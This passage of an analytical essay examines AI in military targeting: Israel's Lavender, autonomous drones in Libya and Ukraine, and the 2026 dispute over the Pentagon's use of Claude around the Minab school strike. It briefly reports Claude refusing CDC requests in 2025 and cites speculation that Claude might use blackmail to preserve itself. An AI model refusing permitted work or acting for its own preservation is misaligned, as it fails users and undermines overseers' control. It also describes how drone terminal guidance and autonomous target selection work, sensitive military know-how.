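A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths raises a separate problem under the rule of proportionality, because killing a cook does not bring the same military advantage as killing a rocket engineer. The IDF says it does not assess proportionality by category of target. If the officers are right that it did, the practice would have been just as questionable with a target list compiled by hand.

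Within weeks of the Lavender report, Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) compared the two sides' accounts and noted that critics had called the program a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine". Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Gospel, Lavender, "Where's Daddy?" and a tool that used mobile phone data to monitor evacuations. It warned that all four relied on faulty data and risked violating the laws of war.

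In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site Netzpolitik, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that found Lavender violates humanitarian law. The German version, *Automatisierte Todeslisten* (2026), reports that they want such systems shut down immediately. If harm is built into the system, more careful approval would not be enough. But much of the harm the officers described came from settings that commanders could have changed, such as the threshold and the civilian allowance, so the case for shutting down Lavender as the army used it is stronger than the case for shutting down all software that ranks targets.

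### How others took up the issue

Many commentators treated Lavender as a different problem from autonomous weapons. Fortune (2024) contrasted it with the "Terminator-style autonomous weapons" that had dominated coverage of AI in war. A week after the report appeared, Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a project at Utrecht University, called Lavender a decision-support system. Human Rights Watch wrote of "digital tools".

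Others applied the language of killer robots to software whose output an officer had to approve. A headline in The Conversation used the phrase "killer algorithms". +972's headline called Lavender "the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree", although, according to the article, people made the most important choices. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in April 2024 that no part of life-and-death decisions should be left to the calculations of algorithms. The campaign had long made the same objection to autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots also treated such software as close to autonomous weapons.

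People who had worked on the issue of autonomous weapons were among the first to respond. Suchman, who had helped write the academics' letter against Project Maven, described the Gospel investigation as the report that "stood out" for those who had been following automated targeting. This suggests that work on killer robots prepared some critics to recognise the problem in Gaza.

Observers abroad could have noticed the software earlier. The London Review of Books observed in an article on the kill lists that the IDF does not always advertise its new capabilities, but it had advertised this one. The book by Unit 8200's commander came out in English in 2021, and Israeli media covered Kochavi's account of the target machine and Colonel Yoav's lecture in 2023. Secrecy therefore cannot fully explain why the software received so little international scrutiny before the war. The officers added evidence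 of how the army used it and who died.

The scrutiny has had few legal or commercial consequences. The International Court of Justice opened hearings in January 2024 on South Africa's accusation of genocide, but that case concerns Israel's conduct as a whole, and no court appears to have ruled on Lavender itself. Microsoft said in September 2025 that it had disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after reports that Unit 8200 stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on its servers. The company cited mass surveillance of civilians and did not mention the selection of targets.

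## Libya and Ukraine, where weapons select targets

The wars in Libya and Ukraine only partly support the view that killer robots were a distraction. That view is more convincing if such weapons hardly existed while armies were already using targeting software. The famous Libyan case is unproven, but by 2026 there was fairly good evidence that drones in Ukraine had killed people after choosing targets themselves. Far more drones there have limited autonomy, in which a pilot picks the target and a computer completes the attack. They operate alongside intelligence software that outsiders have examined much less.

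### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) was monitoring an arms embargo, and its 548-page report described how Turkish weapons helped the government in Tripoli defeat the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The report became famous for two sentences. In the first, the panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. In the second, it wrote that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

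The first sentence does not specify which weapon hit which convoy. The second describes a capability, but a drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one. The panel gave no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 attack, and its annex on the weapon is an infographic.

The panel's phrase "significant casualties" referred to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. The Verge, in an article the ICRC reprinted in its casebook, took the phrase to mean troops, but also noted that the panel had not explicitly said the drones killed anyone.

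The panel attributed Haftar's defeat to remote air technology combined with the effective fusion of intelligence. Its list of embargo violations also included a Harpy, a radar-hunting drone that Rosert and Sauer call fully autonomous, but the press concentrated on the Kargu-2.

### How the press found a first killing

The report came out in March 2021 and drew wide press coverage about two months later. Axios published *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) on 29 May. The Independent's headline, *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*, added that nobody had instructed them to. KPBS (2021), an American public radio station, quoted the panel's passage at length.

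Many journalists did include the main caveat. Axios wrote that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died, and Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted that the panel had not specified. An article preserved by the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, noted that the panel had described the attack only briefly. The idea of a historic first came mostly from the headlines, which reached more people than the caveats did.

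*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), concluded that it was "impossible to say" whether the Kargu-2 qualified as an autonomous weapon. The drone would fit most definitions if it could distinguish many kinds of target, as its manufacturer claimed, but it was closer to a heat-seeking missile if it only locked onto objects and tracked them by camera. Witnesses on the ground could not have told the difference, and even taking the drone apart might not have settled the question.

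UNIDIR still thought the case mattered because someone had used a weapon with advanced autonomous features in a messy war, even though the weapon was probably unreliable. UNIDIR inferred that the first users of autonomous weapons would be those least worried about mistakes.

### How terminal guidance works

Ukraine's drone units took up autonomy mainly because of jamming. Radio noise breaks the link between a drone and its pilot, often just before impact. Terminal guidance lets a weapon lock onto a target and finish the strike without further human intervention, as Varenikova (2026) explained in The New York Times. A typical attack has four steps:

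1. A pilot flies the drone towards the enemy, watching video from its camera.
2. The pilot marks a target on the screen, sometimes after software has drawn a square around it.
3. Jamming cuts the link as the drone approaches.
4. The onboard computer follows the marked object from one video frame to the next and steers the drone into it.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes one drone guidance kit made up of a camera and a computer about the size of a bar of soap. The kit can lock onto a target from a kilometre away, guide the drone by itself for up to three kilometres, and hit vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour.

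According to the Ukrainian defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's long-range drones navigate without satellites by comparing roads and rivers with stored images. Near the target, they recognise military equipment and switch from manual guidance to autonomous control.

Wood and colleagues treat this "last mile" targeting separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an attack. The two differ in what a person has chosen before the machine takes over.

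| Arrangement | What people choose | What the drone chooses | Reported example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | A particular vehicle or position | Its path over the last stretch | Ukrainian short-range attack drones |
| Choice of object at a chosen place | A site to attack | The object to hit there | Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 |
| Free search | An area | Whether to attack, and what | Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, 2024 |

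Under the Pentagon's directive, a drone with only terminal guidance would count as semi-autonomous because the pilot selected the target, but the pilot cannot call off the attack once the link is lost. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes nearly two minutes to fly three kilometres, and in that time a bus could pull up beside the target. CSIS writes that operators can override the autonomous functions, but those functions are most useful when operators have lost contact with the drone.

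The pilot's choice of target may also depend on the machine. In Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), for Radio Svoboda, a soldier says that "you may not even see this target", but the AI detects it from a kilometre away and puts a square on it. In that case the drone contains a small decision-support system, and a pilot who accepts the square is approving a recommendation, much like the officer with the list of eighty buildings.

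### Numbers and success rates

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. CSIS judged in 2025 that full autonomy had not reached the battlefield. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* found that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator to identify targets. The institute also found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

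That assessment was soon out of date. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting on short-range drones to 2025. In spring 2026, AI targeting spread to "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. One of these is the American-designed Hornet. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. Ukraine's use of this one model in those three months therefore matched the whole 2024 order.

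Other widely quoted figures cover all drones. The figure in Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, and includes drones that a pilot steers all the way. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports President Volodymyr Zelensky as saying that mid-range strikes quadrupled between February and April 2026. AI probably contributed to that increase, but a larger supply of drones would also have raised the number of strikes.

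CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, gives an increase from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. The two sources agree on the rate with autonomous navigation but not on the rate without it, which depends heavily on jamming and the pilot's skill. The improvement could therefore be less than twofold or as much as eightfold.

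A "success" in these figures means hitting the intended target or landing within what CSIS calls a "reasonable radius", whether or not the target was lawful. A pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly.

### Drones that chose for themselves

The clearest report of a machine searching for and killing people comes from a Ukrainian test in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), relaying a New Scientist article, describes ten quadcopters sent towards the front near Bakhmut to destroy whatever they encountered. They killed two Russian soldiers. The manufacturer confirmed the deaths, which is better evidence than anyone has produced for Libya, but the test was a one-off and the company had an interest in showing that its product worked.

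On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian specialists found cameras and an Nvidia computer in the wreckage but no antennas, and that none of the roughly six drones in the group had transmitted radio signals. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

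The drone had no antennas, so nobody was steering it, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a link either. The evidence that this one chose a target is the specialists' account of its software. According to The Insider, operators had sent the drone to a petrol station, and its AI, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, chose what to hit there. The drone then failed to get around a nearby building and exploded.

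The Zaporizhzhia drone fits the Geneva definition fairly well, because its software selected an object from a category. Its autonomy made the attack possible without a link to an operator. But people had already put civilians in danger by deciding to attack a petrol station in a city. The drone made a navigation mistake, and a skilled pilot might have avoided the building, hit the tanks and killed more people.

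Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes two other Russian drones as finding and selecting targets themselves: the V2U, which Ukrainian forces intercepted in October 2025, and the newer Geran-4. It is unclear how often they do so in combat.

### Delta and Palantir

Ukraine's intelligence software was in wide use before AI drones were. The table is based on CSIS, Nadibaidze and colleagues, and Wood and colleagues.

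| System | What it combines | Who uses it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Drone video, photographs, sound and text | Almost every unit commander and some other soldiers | A shared map of enemy positions and movements |
| Vezha, part of Delta | Live video from many drones | Operators who log what they see | Priority for the busiest video feeds, and events for the map |
| Griselda | Chat messages, intercepted calls and other intelligence | Gunners and tank crews, among others | Located reports of enemy activity |
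| Kropyva | Coordinates, drone footage and radar data | A reported 90 to 95 per cent of gunners in 2022 | Firing calculations and targets for the nearest battery |
| Palantir's MetaConstellation | Satellite images, heat sensors, drone footage and other data | Ukrainian commanders | A digital model of the battlefield |

Kropyva may not use AI, and experts have described similar artillery software as traditional. In 2025 CSIS expected that Ukrainian tools would "soon" propose and prioritise targets, which suggests that most still helped people see where the enemy was. That is less risky than rating individuals, as Lavender did.

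Because Griselda is connected to Delta, commanders can also check its output against evidence that did not come from the software. When an intercepted call points to enemy activity, a drone operator can fly over and look. Griselda's founder says the software cuts the human labour of processing such material by 99 per cent, which would leave fewer people to notice a mistranslated place name.

Decision-support systems in Ukraine have received little public scrutiny. Nadibaidze and colleagues contrasted "extensive reporting about aerial drones" with the little detail available about either side's use of decision support. They could not establish how often Ukrainian forces used Delta or with what results. Much of the information comes from people promoting the systems. Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, claimed that the company's software was "responsible for most of the targeting in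 Ukraine", but there appears to be no public evidence to test this.

Journalists have written about the software. They called Kropyva an "Uber for artillery", and The Insider's *General AI* (2026) gave Palantir and Delta their own sections alongside one on drones. These accounts describe what the systems do, but no public study of wrongly identified targets in Ukraine seems to exist. Wartime secrecy is one likely reason. Another is sympathy for a country under invasion, an issue that UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* addresses directly. The software also seems to be used mainly to find troops and equipment, whereas officers described bombing family homes in Gaza.

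### Which has mattered more

Until about 2025, decision-support software probably mattered more than autonomy in weapons. Nearly all Ukrainian gunners reportedly used Kropyva in 2022, while AI drones were a tiny share of drone production in 2024. This gives some support to the view that killer robots were a distraction in those years.

The balance has since become much harder to judge. Software helps forces find targets and terminal guidance helps hit them, so each makes the other more valuable. Suppose a unit launches 20 drones a day and 15 per cent succeed. It hits three targets, and finding more would not help much. If the success rate rises to 75 per cent, the same drones could hit 15 targets, but only if scouts and software can find that many.

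An answer would require knowing how many strikes began with a report in Delta or MetaConstellation and how many of those would have happened anyway, but neither figure is public. Other causes may also have mattered more than either technology. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributed Ukraine's recent improvement more to better integration of drones, infantry and artillery than to drones alone. Such integration needs shared information, which suggests the software helped, but it also depends on training and command.

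Drones that search for their own targets, which are autonomous weapons in the strict sense, have so far had far less effect than either terminal guidance or intelligence software. They are also the rarest of the three, and they are what the campaign's original definition covered.

### The case for worrying early

Ukraine shows why campaigners wanted a ban quickly. It has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants to take them out of direct combat. CSIS found that Ukraine's forces hope to use autonomy wherever it helps, leaving people only the decision to attack. Jamming creates a reason to automate that decision too, because it can cut the link between a drone and its operator. The maker of the soap-sized kit is developing a drone that can search an area and attack without communication, and the company already sells much of the necessary hardware.

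Political leaders now express similar worries. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports Zelensky's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. If diplomats had started work only after the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, they would have had no agreed definition to apply to those deaths. This is a strong argument against the view that the campaign was concerned with science fiction, but it does not excuse the neglect of targeting software.

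The campaign's early argument that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants has also held up better than some critics expected. According to CSIS, the targets that the soap-sized kit can recognise include civilian cars and minivans. Soldiers near the front travel in such vehicles, but so do families, and a camera a kilometre away may not show who is inside.

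## The Iran war, the Minab school strike and the dispute over Claude

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's language model, because the company would not let the Pentagon use it for every lawful purpose. The next morning the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and an American strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Many people soon asked whether Claude had picked the school, but no public evidence suggests that it did. The findings reported so far suggest that the strike resulted from an outdated target record that people had not corrected. Neither of the limits Anthropic was defending would have applied to the strike.

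### The contract and the two restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

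In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

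Amodei refused on 26 February. Trump announced the ban at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Congress had created the power to apply this label in 2010 to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military computer systems. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label, Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, was still emailing Amodei about a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

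### Targeting uses that the restrictions left open

The table shows how the wording of the two restrictions applies to some uses of AI in targeting. This is an interpretation, since the court order does not give full definitions.

| Use of Claude | Would either restriction bar it? |
|---|---|
| Summarising intercepted messages about a foreign commander | No |
| Finding and ranking buildings for an officer to approve | No, because an officer decides |
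| Rating foreign residents by their resemblance to known militants, for an officer to approve | No, because an officer decides and the people are not Americans |
| Recommending a weapon or estimating civilian deaths | No |
| Selecting a target and attacking it without a human decision | Yes |
| Monitoring Americans in bulk | Yes |

On this reading, the Pentagon could have used Claude to produce the grain-store list, or even a list like Lavender's, without breaking either restriction. Anthropic did not present itself as an opponent of such work, and Amodei wrote in his 26 February statement that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

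Anthropic's restriction on weapons was therefore similar in scope to the ban the campaign originally sought, but Anthropic gave a different reason for it. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The same unreliability matters when an officer relies on Claude's summary of the evidence, although the officer may notice a mistake.

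### Each side's reasons

Anthropic argued that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law does not address. Amodei said he accepted that the Pentagon made military decisions. He said the proposed limits were based on what the company knew about its own models, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon mainly argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful operations. In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said this referred to a December 2025 meeting at which the company's leaders had said officials would need to call Anthropic in real time for permission to go beyond a restriction. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, although Amodei had confirmed to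 the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

The America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, made a similar case after the California ruling. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This worry is reasonable because the boundary of autonomous warfare is unclear. Specialists disagree about whether a Patriot missile system in auto-fire mode counts as an autonomous weapon, and no commander would want to settle that question with a supplier during an attack.

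But the Pentagon could have solved this problem by choosing another supplier. The label is much harder to justify. The government's lawyers conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. They cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to resolve the problem.

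Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo leaked to The Information. Google agreed that spring to allow use for "any lawful purpose", with a clause on the same two subjects as Anthropic's restrictions. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

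### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. It won in California, where District Judge Rita Lin found the supply-chain label unlawful, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. Michael responded that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

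He could say so partly because the second case was still open. In April the federal appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, and they considered the harm to Anthropic mainly financial.

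On 25 September the same court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in military systems was a security risk. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the judges thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of supply-chain risk the law covers. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November.

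These cases are about procurement law, free speech and fair procedure. Neither court had to decide how much the Pentagon may rely on a language model when choosing bombing targets.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The war, which the United States named Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that within 24 hours the attackers had hit more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System and had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* (Baker, 2026) reports that American forces hit 6,000 targets in the first two weeks. That is nearly 430 a day, about the same as Israel's rate in the first 35 days of its war in Gaza. By late March the Trump administration was claiming 11,000 targets, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*.

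Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets, but insisted that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Nothing known about the Minab strike contradicts Cooper, since people approved it too, on the basis of an incorrect record.

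Accounts of Claude's part in this differ:

- The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that Claude "does not directly create targets", but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.
- Baker writes that Palantir added language models to Maven in late 2024, years after the core system was working, and that analysts use them to search and summarise reports. Older kinds of AI detect objects and match weapons to targets.
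- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes Claude as part of Maven and states that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

The Decoder's claim is the hardest to accept. It summarises earlier reports, and its figure is so close to the number of targets that forces hit that day that it may credit Claude with everything that passed through Maven. The New York Times' wording allows for a larger role for Claude than Baker's does, since pointing out places of interest is a step towards nominating them as targets. The Pentagon has not published a description of Claude's role that would settle the matter.

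The campaign's speed did not bring a quick victory. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and effectively blockading the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials also said the software had largely worked as intended, and the people using it may have been unable to keep up.

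### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that an American Tomahawk missile allegedly aimed at the base hit the school. Baker writes that American forces struck the building at least twice during the morning session.

The school had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website, was active on social media and was visible on Google Maps.

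Reported death tolls range from about 120 children to 182 people. Iranian state media gave the highest figure, which appears in a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, gives one of the lower figures.

| Source | Reported deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in Egypt Independent | 168 children and 14 adults |
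| Baker | 175 to 180 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12 |
| Gizmodo | At least 175 people, most of them children |
| Klare | More than 170 people, mostly pupils |
| Air Force Times | At least 168 people |
| Albergotti | More than 150 people |
| The Decoder | An estimated 120 children |

Only some of these figures include adults, and several probably come from the same early reports. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so the figures cannot be compared with an official American account.

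### How the school stayed on the target list

A former senior official, quoted by Baker, said the building had been on a target list for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency's database still classed it as a military site. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and noted this in an intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the armed forces use to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the record. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, identifies the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

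The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2020, Congress's auditors had already criticised long-standing problems.

The New York Times reported that planners used seven-year-old satellite imagery. That would date it to about 2019, several years after the wall was built and around the time the analyst noticed the changes. The age of the imagery is therefore only a partial explanation. If it showed the wall and the separate entrance, a careful comparison with older images might have revealed the change.

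The military had several later chances to catch the mistake. According to Albergotti's sources, when planners choose fixed targets in advance, US Central Command usually keeps a list of them, which military lawyers examine. Reviewers check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. The weakness of this procedure is that the software checks a target only after a person becomes suspicious, and a reviewer with an outdated record had little reason to be.

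American doctrine also includes "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not publicly known whether the review included vetting.

The strike resembles the grain-store case, in which every check relied on the same old report. But the record at Minab came from people, and there is no evidence that software placed the school on the list or raised its priority. Maven may have carried this human error forward by displaying the target, suggesting a weapon for it and passing on the order.

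### The question of whether Claude chose the school

People almost immediately suspected that AI had played a part in the strike. The press had already reported that the American military used Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had been front-page news the day before the strike. Baker writes that within days the coverage centred on whether Claude had selected the school. He mentions The New Yorker, which asked whether Claude could be trusted to obey orders in combat and whether it might use blackmail to preserve itself.

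Officials investigating the strike examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, according to The New York Times, but their preliminary finding was different. On 11 March The Washington Post (2026) reported that the strike probably resulted from an intelligence error on the target list. A week later Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since software could have compared the images or found the school with an internet search.

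Most of these sources were anonymous. One who gave his name, Jack Shanahan, was the first director of Project Maven and so had a reason to defend the technology, although he also warned about relying too much on machines. The claim that AI would have caught the mistake is hypothetical. American forces already had software that could compare images, and either they did not use it on the school or it did not help. The sources' main point is better supported because it agrees with the reports on the investigation.

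Some coverage also linked the strike to killer robots. Gizmodo blamed outdated data for the strike in a headline that included the words "as Pentagon Fights for Autonomous Weapons". The two stories involved the same department and company, but a Tomahawk that flies to a target chosen by people is not an autonomous weapon. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) was closer to the point, quoting a Ukrainian drone developer who saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

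### Baker's argument

Kevin Baker, who writes about the history of computing, argued in The Guardian on 26 March that the debate about Claude was a distraction. He drew on the scholar Morgan Ames, who calls technologies "charismatic" when they attract attention and credit that belong elsewhere. In Baker's view, critics and enthusiasts both contribute to this by keeping the technology at the centre of every argument. By 2026 the public debate on AI was about chatbots, and people discussed Minab in terms such as alignment and hallucination, which did not suit the older technology involved in targeting. Baker's complaint about the focus on chatbots is much like the earlier one about killer robots.

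He argues that Minab belongs to a long series of failures in which armed forces trusted their own records. The closest parallel is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA wanted to hit a Yugoslav procurement office and had its street address but not its coordinates. Analysts worked out a location from three outdated maps and chose a building 300 metres away, to which the embassy had recently moved. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's database did not include it. Successive reviews relied on one another, so one mistake looked like several independent confirmations. An analyst telephoned on the night of the strike to express doubts, but could not explain them well enough to stop it.

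Baker also discusses the Vietnam War, when the United States dropped 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh trail to detect supply lorries. Computers in Thailand predicted where convoys would be, and aircraft bombed those places. The North Vietnamese fooled the sensors with herds of animals and recordings of engines. The air force claimed that the campaign destroyed or damaged 46,000 lorries. The CIA found that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of lorries believed to exist in all of North Vietnam, but nobody outside the system could challenge its count.

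Baker concludes from these cases that organisations depend, though they rarely admit it, on people who interpret the rules and notice when a case does not fit them. Such people look inefficient because they hold meetings, ask questions and cause delays. Palantir's software turned the procedure into columns on a screen and, in his view, removed the moments when someone might have objected. He blames the people who decided to speed up targeting and start the war, and thinks calling Minab an "AI problem" gives them "a place to hide".

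On present evidence, Baker is right about the order of importance. A wrong database entry explains the attack on the school, and no one has shown that Claude contributed. But he exaggerates when he writes that "nobody was arguing about Maven". Two weeks before his article appeared, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, "including the use of the Maven Smart System", had identified the school as a target. Interest in Claude may have drawn some people's attention to Maven, much as the controversy over killer robots prepared some critics to notice the software used in Gaza.

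### Whether speed left too little time to check

Baker also thinks speed mattered. He writes that people failed to update a database, and that other people "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". He points out that a search engine could have found the school, but says nobody was going to search at 1,000 decisions an hour.

That figure was a goal for army exercises, however, not the pace of the war. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is about 42 an hour. The school was also a fixed target that had been on a list for years, so there was time to check it before the day of the attack. And the bombing of the embassy in Belgrade shows that a faulty record can lead to deaths even when Maven isn't used.

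Baker gives two other pieces of evidence for the value of going slowly. Marc Garlasco, who was in charge of choosing high-value targets for the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, none of which killed its intended target. This shows that accurate bombs are no use with bad intelligence, but it is less clear that more time would have improved it.

The other is a 2005 study by John Fyfe, an American air force officer, of urgent strikes in the same invasion. British officers led some shifts at the air operations centre and reconsidered risks before approving an attack. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents or significant civilian harm. This evidence is more direct, but the British also had stricter rules of engagement, which may explain much of the difference.

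A better argument about speed concerns the number of targets rather than the seconds spent on each. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, relaying The Washington Post, reports that hundreds of new locations were added to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war. Each came with a large file, some of it years old. It is not known whether the school was among the additions, but reviewers had to divide their attention between old and new entries. Software that makes adding targets easier increases the work of checking them, unless it also speeds up the checks.

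Even so, the Pentagon could have checked the first day's targets properly. If checking a recent satellite image and searching the internet took half an hour per target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for fifty analysts. Albergotti writes that thousands of people help to build such lists. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career for two decades while the armed forces concentrated on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. The shortage of experienced staff therefore began before Maven, but commanders have little reason to hire more people when the system is promoted as needing fewer.

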